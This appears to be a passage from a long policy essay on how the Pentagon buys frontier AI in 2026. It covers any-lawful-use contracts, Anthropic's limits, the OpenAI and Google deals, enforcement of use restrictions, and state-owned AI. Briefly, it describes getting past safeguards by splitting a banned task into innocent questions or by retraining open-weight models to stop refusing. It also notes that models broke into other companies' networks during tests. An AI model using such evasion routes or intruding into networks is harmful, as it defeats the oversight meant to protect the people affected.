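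One document that The Intercept obtained suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. It described special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

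The Pentagon might buy a model directly from its developer or get it as part of another company's product, as with Anthropic's Claude in software from the defence contractor Palantir. Tillipman points out that in the second case, a separate agreement between the two companies may govern what the military can do, so an any-lawful-use term in the Pentagon's own contract might not be enough to allow every lawful use.

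### Who accepted, and what they say they kept

Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth moved to ban the company from defence work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on the same day, 27 February 2026. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

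The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause doesn't forbid the use if none of them requires human control. OpenAI also runs the models in its own cloud arrangement rather than on the weapons, keeps control of its classifiers, and involves staff with security clearances. These safeguards are meaningful obstacles, although a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

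OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. This soon became important because NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The wording OpenAI has published gives a date for that directive only in a sentence about testing. Tillipman thinks outsiders can't tell how the contract would treat later changes without seeing the full agreement.

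After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their contract a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that also covers personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract excluded those agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

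Google followed in April. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and that xAI already had an agreement for classified work. Google says it still opposes AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing the news site The Information, reports that Google also can't veto particular uses.

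Google can still decline other military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. An any-lawful-use term covers how the military uses a product it has bought, but doesn't oblige the company to build anything else the military requests.

By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the list doesn't mean the Pentagon had eight frontier models to choose from.

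The public knows less about the safeguards xAI and Google kept than about OpenAI's. OpenAI's February papers have a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' agreements on classified networks.

### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

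In September 2026 Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single frontier model, Claude, for classified work. He said this was true "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". If Claude had fallen behind, he argued, soldiers would have been stuck with an inferior tool. "Every month this industry changes — maybe every week", he said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

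The models also have different strengths. Michael said users of Palantir's military software preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but his general point doesn't depend on this ranking. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that people who can compare answers from several models will learn sooner that they don't all work the same way.

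Having several suppliers only helps if the military can switch between them. Hegseth's strategy therefore requires standard interfaces, so that engineers can replace a component without the original contractor's help. Michael estimates that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, more than six months after the break. Switching is therefore possible, but too slow for a commander to do during an operation.

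Having several suppliers also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A developer that insists on a limit risks losing the work to a company that doesn't.

This argument partly undermines the case for any-lawful-use terms, though. If one developer forbids a task and the Pentagon has three other good models, the Pentagon can use one of those. Supporters could answer that nobody knows in advance which tasks a war will require, and that all the leading developers might adopt the same limit. Open-source models, which Michael has also sought, protect better against both problems because the military can run its own copy without the developer's involvement.

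### Whether the law is enough

The most serious objection is that something can be lawful only because lawmakers haven't dealt with it yet. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data from brokers. If they use AI to analyse it all, he said, the result may be mass surveillance of Americans, which current law doesn't prohibit. This gap mattered less when no agency had enough analysts to read everything it bought.

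OpenAI's amendment is meant to close this gap for its own models. If Jain is right about the law, the amendment forbids something the law allows, so the Pentagon has in practice accepted a limit stricter than "any lawful use". The Pentagon may be less absolute about the principle than Hegseth's order implies. Tillipman questions how much the amendment achieves, since it bans only "intentional" surveillance and the government could call what it learns about Americans incidental to another task.

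She also objects that the executive decides what is lawful at the moment of use. A contractor that disagrees can usually only dispute the decision afterwards, which may take months or years. It might receive money, but the operation will already be over. Secrecy makes this worse, because neither the public nor most lawmakers can check an interpretation they haven't seen. NSPM-11 promises respect for civil liberties and makes commanders accountable for it. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this as "lip service".

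Supporters answer that a democracy already has institutions to handle these problems. The Constitution and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract permits. Courts can stop unlawful programmes, Congress can change the law and hold closed hearings, and military lawyers can advise a commander before a strike. A developer's staff have no special authority to interpret the laws of war, and often can't see the secret facts they would need to do so.

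This is a good reply where those institutions can act. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, which shows that courts will check the Pentagon even on national security. But Anthropic knew what the Pentagon had done and could afford to sue. A person whose data an agency has secretly bought and analysed probably wouldn't know there was anything to challenge. Military lawyers can act sooner, but they work for the same executive whose interpretation is in question. A Senate committee approved limits on autonomous weapons in June, but it was uncertain whether they would become law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

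Tillipman also wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, and doesn't think contracts are a good substitute. She and the administration therefore mostly agree on who should ultimately decide. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime, when an any-lawful-use term lets the military proceed until somebody with authority stops it.

The argument from democracy also has a limit, which some of its supporters seem willing to exceed. It justifies the Pentagon in refusing to buy AI on terms it dislikes. In line with this, NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The argument less clearly justifies punishing a company for declining to sell. In October, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s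 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. If cooperation means accepting the military's terms, developers would be less free to refuse than sellers normally are.

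## The view that developers may set limits on military use

Sellers can normally refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, and some AI developers think the same should hold when the buyer is a military. They want to be free to set use restrictions, which are limits on what customers may do with their AI, and to refuse to supply a military that won't accept them. People can hold this view and still want to arm their country. Anthropic has defended it most publicly, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified American networks. The Pentagon used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

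### The case for limits

A developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, because it trained the model and tested it on many kinds of task. Amodei argues that frontier AI isn't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and that supplying it for them would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He accepts that such weapons may one day become critical to national defence. He says the Pentagon didn't accept Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable.

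Developers don't fully understand their models either. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts have had little evidence behind them, and pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. A developer may also not know how its model handles secret military data. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said plainly that they would work with developers to understand how the companies test their models. If developers shared their test results fully, the military would gain much of their knowledge and could still make the decision itself.

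A simpler argument is that a company may choose what it sells, whether or not it is the best judge of the risks. When Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer." Amodei accepts that the buyer has the same freedom, and says it is the Pentagon's prerogative to choose contractors that fit its vision.

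Some uses may also be legal but wrong. Like Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Amodei worries about AI analysis of the personal data that US agencies buy. He thinks such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available, and unlike a lawsuit, it can protect people before anyone discovers the surveillance.

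PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) presents Anthropic's demand for a human in the "kill chain" (the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike) as a partial protection for democracy. A person who has to approve a strike can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a machine might carry it out.

If models become reliable enough, much of Anthropic's case for its limit on autonomous weapons will probably disappear. Its case for the limit on mass surveillance will probably get stronger as models improve, because a better model can learn more about people from the same data.

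### How company policies changed

Google's involvement in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone footage, led to the first large staff protest over military AI. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google didn't renew the contract, which was worth about $9 million by one estimate.

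That June, Google published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These rules would not obviously have excluded Maven itself. Software that labels vehicles in a video isn't a weapon, but it facilitates injury if someone uses the labels to choose targets.

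Until 2024, OpenAI's terms prohibited all "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept. About eighteen months after dropping that ban, the company had a Pentagon contract to build prototypes for purposes that included warfighting. Its current red lines prohibit only three kinds of use.

Google dropped its list of excluded applications in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the company explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also cited global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share their values should work with them to support national security. Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits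 of each project substantially outweighed the risks.

The new policy may often lead to the same decision as the old one. But outsiders could more easily check whether Google was building a weapon than how it weighed benefits against risks, especially if the project is secret.

Google signed its agreement for classified work in April 2026, after some of its staff had tried to prevent it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner says he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, but couldn't get Google to evaluate it. He says senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and that the company then quietly signed. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director resigned in June over the company's Pentagon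 contracts.

Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Sofia Liguori left over existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI, as 王 (2026) relays in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that it protects employees who raise concerns from retaliation. Liguori, however, said people there were afraid to speak.

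The resignations had not reversed the agreement by late October. The 2018 protesters had an easier task because they were asking Google to give up one small contract. By 2026 Google's main rivals had signed similar agreements, and the government had shown with Anthropic that a company could suffer for refusing. The resignations also left fewer critics inside Google to object next time.

The Pentagon's position changed during these years too. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's original contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses, and the Pentagon asked for one later. Anthropic could therefore say that it was defending existing terms. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, is more sceptical of the developers, telling The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were proclaiming firm limits on autonomous weapons long after signing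 contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. That phrase can cover harmless office software as well as drones, so the contracts don't prove that either company broke its word, but they make the limits harder for outsiders to interpret.

### How a use restriction works

Suppose a military analyst asks a commercial model to compile files on everyone who attended a protest, and the developer prohibits this. The developer can enforce the prohibition in several ways.

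A developer can forbid a task in its usage policy, which it can usually rewrite whenever it likes, and it can end a contract if the customer breaks the terms, as OpenAI says it could do with the Pentagon's. Neither step prevents an analyst from making the request. Trained refusals and classifiers can block the request immediately, but they make mistakes. An analyst could divide the task into innocent-looking questions, and a safeguard strict enough to catch them all might also block legitimate intelligence work.

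Finally, the developer can watch for violations and suspend the account. Microsoft's dealings with Israel show that violations can be hard to detect even in a company's own data centres. In May 2025, after an internal review and further work by an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. By late September Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

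The investigators studied Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this type of investigation. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. Microsoft could stop the use within weeks of learning about it, but it needed journalists to find it. The promise of privacy that attracts customers, including armies, to a cloud service also makes the service's rules difficult to enforce.

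A classified network adds to this problem because the developer's ordinary staff can't inspect what users are doing, and the public may never see the contract. How much control the developer keeps depends on who runs the model. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement with the Pentagon lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Its security-cleared engineers can also work alongside combat commands, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained. They may see more than anyone at Microsoft did, but the government grants their clearances, and they can't tell the public about a secret operation they think violates the contract.

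OpenAI, while defending its own deal, said that other developers, which it didn't name, have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi notes that it is unclear how much of Anthropic's protection was written into its contract. Anthropic also couldn't see everything its tools were used for. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether they had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Anthropic's two limits wouldn't have prohibited a strike that a person had ordered. But if a developer can't find out whether the military used its model in a strike, it is unlikely to find out whether a person made the decision.

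The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has almost nothing except the licence to limit military use. It can train the model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but a skilled user can train it to stop refusing. The user doesn't have to run the developer's classifiers, and the developer gets no records of use and has no account to suspend. It could sue over a breach of the licence if it learned of one.

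Microsoft says it also can't see how customers use ordinary software on their own machines, or what Israel's defence ministry does in clouds that other companies provide, and its reviews covered neither. A developer that wants to enforce its restrictions therefore has a strong reason to keep running the model itself, but this arrangement also makes commanders nervous about depending on the model.

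### Whether executives gain a veto over defence

The hardest objection to answer is the administration's argument that unelected executives shouldn't overrule an elected government on matters of war. If a country's best AI comes from a handful of companies, those companies could decide which military operations are possible.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's limits concern broad areas of use, not individual operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and in his earlier statement he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. If a company announces its limits before the sale, the Pentagon can plan around them or buy from someone else. Setting such limits gives a company much less power than approving each mission would, and I don't think "veto" is a fair word for it as long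 as other suppliers exist.

Setting limits is harder to separate from making operational decisions once a war begins, because somebody has to interpret the limits. A commander might approve an area and a type of vehicle, then send a drone that picks which vehicle to hit. People could disagree about whether a human selected the target. If the developer's staff or classifiers settle that question, the company is making something close to an operational decision.

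OpenAI's agreement seems to give the supplier more continuing control than Anthropic's two limits did, because OpenAI's safeguards run every time someone uses the model. Unless the redacted section on oversight limits OpenAI's discretion over those safeguards, the Pentagon accepted a good deal of that control when it signed, which is hard to reconcile with the principle it invoked against Anthropic.

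Governments also have ways to keep a supplier from gaining a veto. Israel negotiated strict controls into its cloud contract with Google and Amazon because officials feared that pressure from employees or shareholders might lead the companies to withdraw service, according to BHRRC, a group that monitors businesses' human rights records. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the military could replace them, so its refusal need not have left troops without a tool in the middle of a war. But the offer was voluntary, and another company might not make one.

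The lack of accountability causes a different problem for people who want these limits, because executives who can impose a restriction without a vote can also remove it the same way, as OpenAI did in 2024 and Google did in 2025. A law would be harder to undo. People who rely on a developer to prevent mass surveillance therefore need its managers to keep resisting commercial and political pressure.

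### Whether the work moves to a less careful supplier

Critics also argue that use restrictions achieve nothing, because a military that one company refuses will go to another with fewer scruples. Project Maven is good evidence for the first half of this claim. Palantir took over Google's work, the programme grew, and by 2025 the Pentagon was willing to spend up to $1.3 billion on the programme's main software system. Google gave up a small contract and some influence over how the technology developed, and eight years later it was supplying AI for classified work.

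Something similar may have happened in Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200, the unit Microsoft cut off, planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, CBS News reports. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions. EFF, a digital-rights group that welcomed Microsoft's decision, had written to Google and Amazon about their human rights promises and got no substantive answer from either. In the United States, the Pentagon quickly turned to Anthropic's competitors.

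It is harder to show that the replacements were less careful. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and within days it had added the ban on domestic surveillance using purchased data. Anthropic's refusal may have contributed to this by drawing attention to the issue and making a weaker deal embarrassing for OpenAI, but nobody can say what OpenAI would have signed otherwise. Google's agreement looks looser, since Google reportedly can't veto particular uses.

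Replacing a model can also take a long time, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude showed. Despite Hegseth's ban, Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Delay can help if Congress uses the time to pass a law, but otherwise it does little good.

Some supporters would refuse even if refusing changed nothing, because they don't want to take part in something they consider wrong. Liguori's resignation makes sense on these grounds whether or not Google hires a replacement. This is a respectable reason for a person or a company to refuse, but it doesn't make the refusal a check on the government.

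The two objections also weaken each other. A developer that the military can easily replace has no veto, so the worry about unelected executives is serious only when the developer is hard to replace and its restriction will actually restrain the military. In 2026 the Pentagon had several alternatives, so Anthropic's limits delayed and inconvenienced it but didn't stop it from getting frontier AI on other terms. That would change if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits. OpenAI says several of them broadly share its red lines, but the terms that have become public differ in what they prohibit and in who can enforce them.

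## The view that the state should build or own its most capable AI

If every leading developer insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it or go without frontier AI. Some people think no government should be in that position. They want the state to own the computers that run its AI, the models, or even the companies that make them. People call several of these arrangements "sovereign AI", but an argument that justifies buying chips may not justify taking over OpenAI.

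### Why a government might not want to depend on companies

Even a developer that never refuses a military's requests could become an unreliable supplier. A developer that spends more than it earns could go bankrupt, or its shareholders could sell it to a buyer the government distrusts. Spies could also steal its models. A model's weights (its trained parameters) fit on a few hard disks, and a thief who copied them would have most of what the developer paid for. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. The same year, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that defending a model against the most capable states would take years of work and probably help from national security agencies.

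Supporters of this view usually cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. The US government owns the country's warheads, and the companies that help make them have no say in where they go. If a single AI system could do the work of thousands of hackers or weapons designers, its owner would have power that democracies normally reserve for the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected the US government to be running some kind of project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, by 2027 or 2028.

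This argument depends on the forecast behind it, since few people would want the state to own AI that only did routine work such as summarising reports. Governments also fail to keep secrets. The US National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 other attackers used one of them in a cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals.

Dees (2026), a retired American major general, makes a more moderate case in *A retired general's warning*, a commentary for Fortune. He objects that the Pentagon buys access to AI while private companies control its training, testing and development. He thinks this gives "unaccountable private firms effective veto power" over how the country uses it. He wants the government and its closest allies to have models that they can inspect, change and deploy without permission. They could get these from a government-led project, from trusted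 research institutions, or by having open-weight models designed for defence. He would have the government keep working with companies, which he considers a source of extraordinary innovation.

Dees compares AI with other military technology, writing, "We build our own ships." But two companies, General Dynamics Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls, build the Navy's nuclear submarines. The government controls the submarines because it sets the requirements, pays for the work and owns the result. That is a good argument for the state getting full rights over a model that a company has built, but it does little to show that the state should build the model itself.

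### Owning the data centres

A military with its own data centres can use AI on secret data without relying on a commercial cloud, and no cloud company can cut it off. But it has to pay for buildings, electricity and chips that may be outdated within a few years. It would still need to buy the chips from companies such as Nvidia and to find a model. If it gets the model from a commercial developer, the developer can set terms even if the military owns the computers.

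The Pentagon asked for money to do this in its 2027 budget. Defence Blog, a military news site, drew attention to a budget line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which had received nothing in the previous two years, and treated it as the whole programme. It was actually the smallest of three lines with that purpose. The Department of War requested $46 billion in total:

| Budget line | Request |
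|---|---|
| Equipment bought by the defence secretary's office | $29.5 billion |
| Operations of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks | $12.3 billion |
| Equipment bought by the same agency | $4.2 billion |

Officials call the $29.5 billion part the "AI Arsenal". It would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, built to the standard for highly classified work, and for their first chips and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The full $46 billion would also cover regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some beside military commands, and computers in containers that troops could take with them. The department also mentions a "strategic training core", so it apparently wants to train models as well as run them.

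Defence Blog takes "sovereign" to mean that the government owns and controls the computers outright. That is true of the AI Arsenal, which a Pentagon official described as government-owned. But the department also wants to spend some of the $46 billion on facilities that contractors would own and operate, so the government would own only part of the finished system.

Every dollar depended on the same reconciliation bill as most of the drone money. MeriTalk called this "a major gamble" in April, and by the end of the year the gamble seemed to be failing. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that in June Senate appropriators had cast doubt on another defence reconciliation bill. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" in its current form, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*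 (2026). He suggested that any smaller version would have to cover the gap that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

Appropriators could still move the $46 billion for AI infrastructure into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft did this for nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's reconciliation request, including munitions, missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not approved the AI money through either reconciliation or the ordinary budget.

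Oversight is an obstacle as well as money. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House's defence spending bill requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases. A military with data centres also has to pay for software. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that commands mostly buy AI software from their operations and maintenance budgets, which the war with Iran had drained. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, but the request included no dedicated funding for such software. Lackey's employer sells AI planning software to the military, so he stands to gain from such funding, but commanders would have little use for chips without software to run on them.

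### Running open-weight models in-house

Unlike a data centre, an open-weight model protects the military from losing access, because the developer can't withdraw a copy that the military already has. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) adds that the military could hire any competent contractor to retrain or repair the model. Only the developer can do this with a closed model, because it is unlikely to share the weights with a rival.

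CSIS compares model weights to the technical data that mechanics need to service an aircraft. When the US Army chose a new assault aircraft, it picked a company that offered full access to the technical data. It rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder hadn't fully met its requirements for a modular design. The Army evidently thought that freedom from a single supplier was worth the extra money. Open models could also help a military that never uses them, because having an alternative lets it bargain harder with closed developers.

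The military would have to take over work that a closed developer normally does, such as testing the model, adding safeguards and fixing faults. It would also depend on companies for the next model, and a company that publishes one set of weights has no duty to publish another. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and wanted the effect on costs measured.

Supply is another difficulty for Dees's plan, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Dees presents DeepSeek's as a threat. An American general is unlikely to build a headquarters around a Chinese model, because nobody can be sure what its developers trained it to do. The plan therefore requires an American organisation to keep paying for models near the frontier and hand over the weights.

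Dees asks for "open-source" models that the United States and its allies can control, but once a developer publishes a model, China can download it too. A government could get control without giving its rivals the same model by buying a private copy of the weights from a closed developer. This would cost more, and the developer would want assurances that the copy wouldn't leak. But it seems to answer Dees's complaint better, because the military would get a frontier model that nobody else could switch off.

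### Commissioning a military model

A defence ministry could instead commission its own model, trained on secret data and not bound by any company's usage policy. This makes sense for a narrow military task, such as recognising submarines by their sound, but much less sense for a general-purpose model.

*Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, argues that a military would need prohibitive amounts of computing, money, engineers and time to build its own model, and that commercial models would be far ahead by the time it finished. The paper says the US military learned this from CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, chatbots for the Army and the Air Force. But it also finds that all existing military uses of language models rely on models from civilian companies. The two projects are therefore better evidence about keeping up with commercial products than about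 training a frontier model from scratch, which no military is known to have tried.

The usual compromise is to train an open-weight model further on military texts. IDSA reports that this makes the model better at handling military subjects. A military gets most of the benefit of its secret data at a fraction of the cost, but the result still depends on how good the original model was.

### A national project, or nationalisation

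In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China does. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. This would be a public–private project rather than the secret government laboratory that the name suggests. Companies would still do nearly all of the work, while the state would gain influence over its pace and direction.

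President Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The mission directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research with its national laboratories and private companies, but it leaves frontier AI development to companies.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose the commission's idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a crash project would alarm China, because whoever built superintelligence first might be able to dominate everyone else. China would respond, perhaps by stealing the work, sabotaging the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bombing the data centres. They expect this threat to deter every major power from racing for dominance, much as nuclear retaliation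 deters a first strike, and they call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction".

The warning about provoking China is persuasive, but it also applies to company projects. If China would attack a government data centre to prevent American superintelligence, it would have the same motive to attack a company's. A declared national project may be more provocative because nobody could mistake it for ordinary business. However, a government can negotiate and commit to limits with another government, which competing companies can't easily do.

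*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, considers the more radical step of merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race between American developers, which might leave more time for safety, but it might also intensify the race with China. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a single project would be easier to guard but would become the world's most attractive target for spies.

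Hadshar and Davidson fear concentrated power most. With several developers, each one limits what the others can do, and the government has to deal with all of them. If one project had the only highly capable AI, the few people in charge of it could become very hard to resist, whether they were officials or executives. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single project, but thought it more important to make either arrangement work well than to campaign for one.

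The best reply to the claim that only a state can legitimately control very capable AI is that democratic governments are legitimate partly because other institutions can restrain them. A president who controlled the only such system would no longer need a supplier's consent, and might eventually need fewer of the soldiers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order. Supporters of state control would have to explain how Congress and the courts could oversee the project despite its secrecy.

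Nationalisation would go further still by giving the state a developer's models, research and management. The government would have to compensate the owners, and the leading developers are worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars. A president would probably need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without it. The purchase might also bring less than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the government would acquire rental contracts instead of the hardware, and employees could resign at any time.

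Buying part of a company is easier. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The Department of War's 2027 budget request includes $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in dual-use technologies, including AI hardware, and reinvest the returns. A minority stake might help to keep a struggling supplier in business or out of foreign ownership, but it wouldn't entitle the Pentagon to use a model in ways the developer forbids.

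### How far the Manhattan Project is a precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a popular comparison for AI. The comparison is less useful than its popularity suggests, although its flaws aren't always the ones critics expect.

The Manhattan Project could recruit physicists from universities, many of them refugees from Europe. The war gave them a strong reason to join, and few had a lucrative alternative. An AI researcher today can leave a government project for a company that pays far more, and some would leave on principle, as some employees did at Google. Citizenship rules need not stop a government AI project. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, depended heavily on foreign-born scientists, and the government could make similar exceptions again.

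Secrecy was imperfect even in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. AI would be harder to hide because researchers have published many of the basic methods, the public uses the products every day, and large data centres are visible by satellite. A state project could still protect its model weights and newest techniques, which a rival would want most.

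The greatest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that AI has customers outside the government. Nobody else could buy a bomb, so the state lost no sales by taking over the work. AI developers use their customers' money to pay for the next model, and learn from customers where the current one fails. A state project that stopped selling its models would lose that revenue and feedback. If it kept selling them, the government would be running a large software company and handling its users' complaints.

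The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. That is less than the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure and about one-twentieth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A government that spends over a trillion dollars a year on defence could still fund a national AI project if it thought its survival was at stake. But taxpayers would have to provide the money that shareholders now invest, and they would bear the loss if the project failed.

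Speed is the best argument for comparing a state AI project to the Manhattan Project. The Army took charge of the project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years later. A government can move very fast in an emergency, when it has one clear goal and gives it almost unlimited priority, but it is slower in peacetime. Nearly eight months after the Pentagon published its request for AI infrastructure funding, it had received none of the money, and developers had released several new models in the meantime. A government might speed up AI most by doing what companies can't do for themselves, such as approving power stations and transmission lines.

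Contractors supplied much of the engineering and management for the Manhattan Project, although the government owned the plants and the bombs. People who cite the project as a triumph of the state also tend to leave out the companies' role. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The closest modern equivalent would be a state-owned data centre in which OpenAI's or Google's staff trained a model for the government. That arrangement is plausible, but it would still depend on those companies agreeing to take part.

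### Countries without a frontier developer

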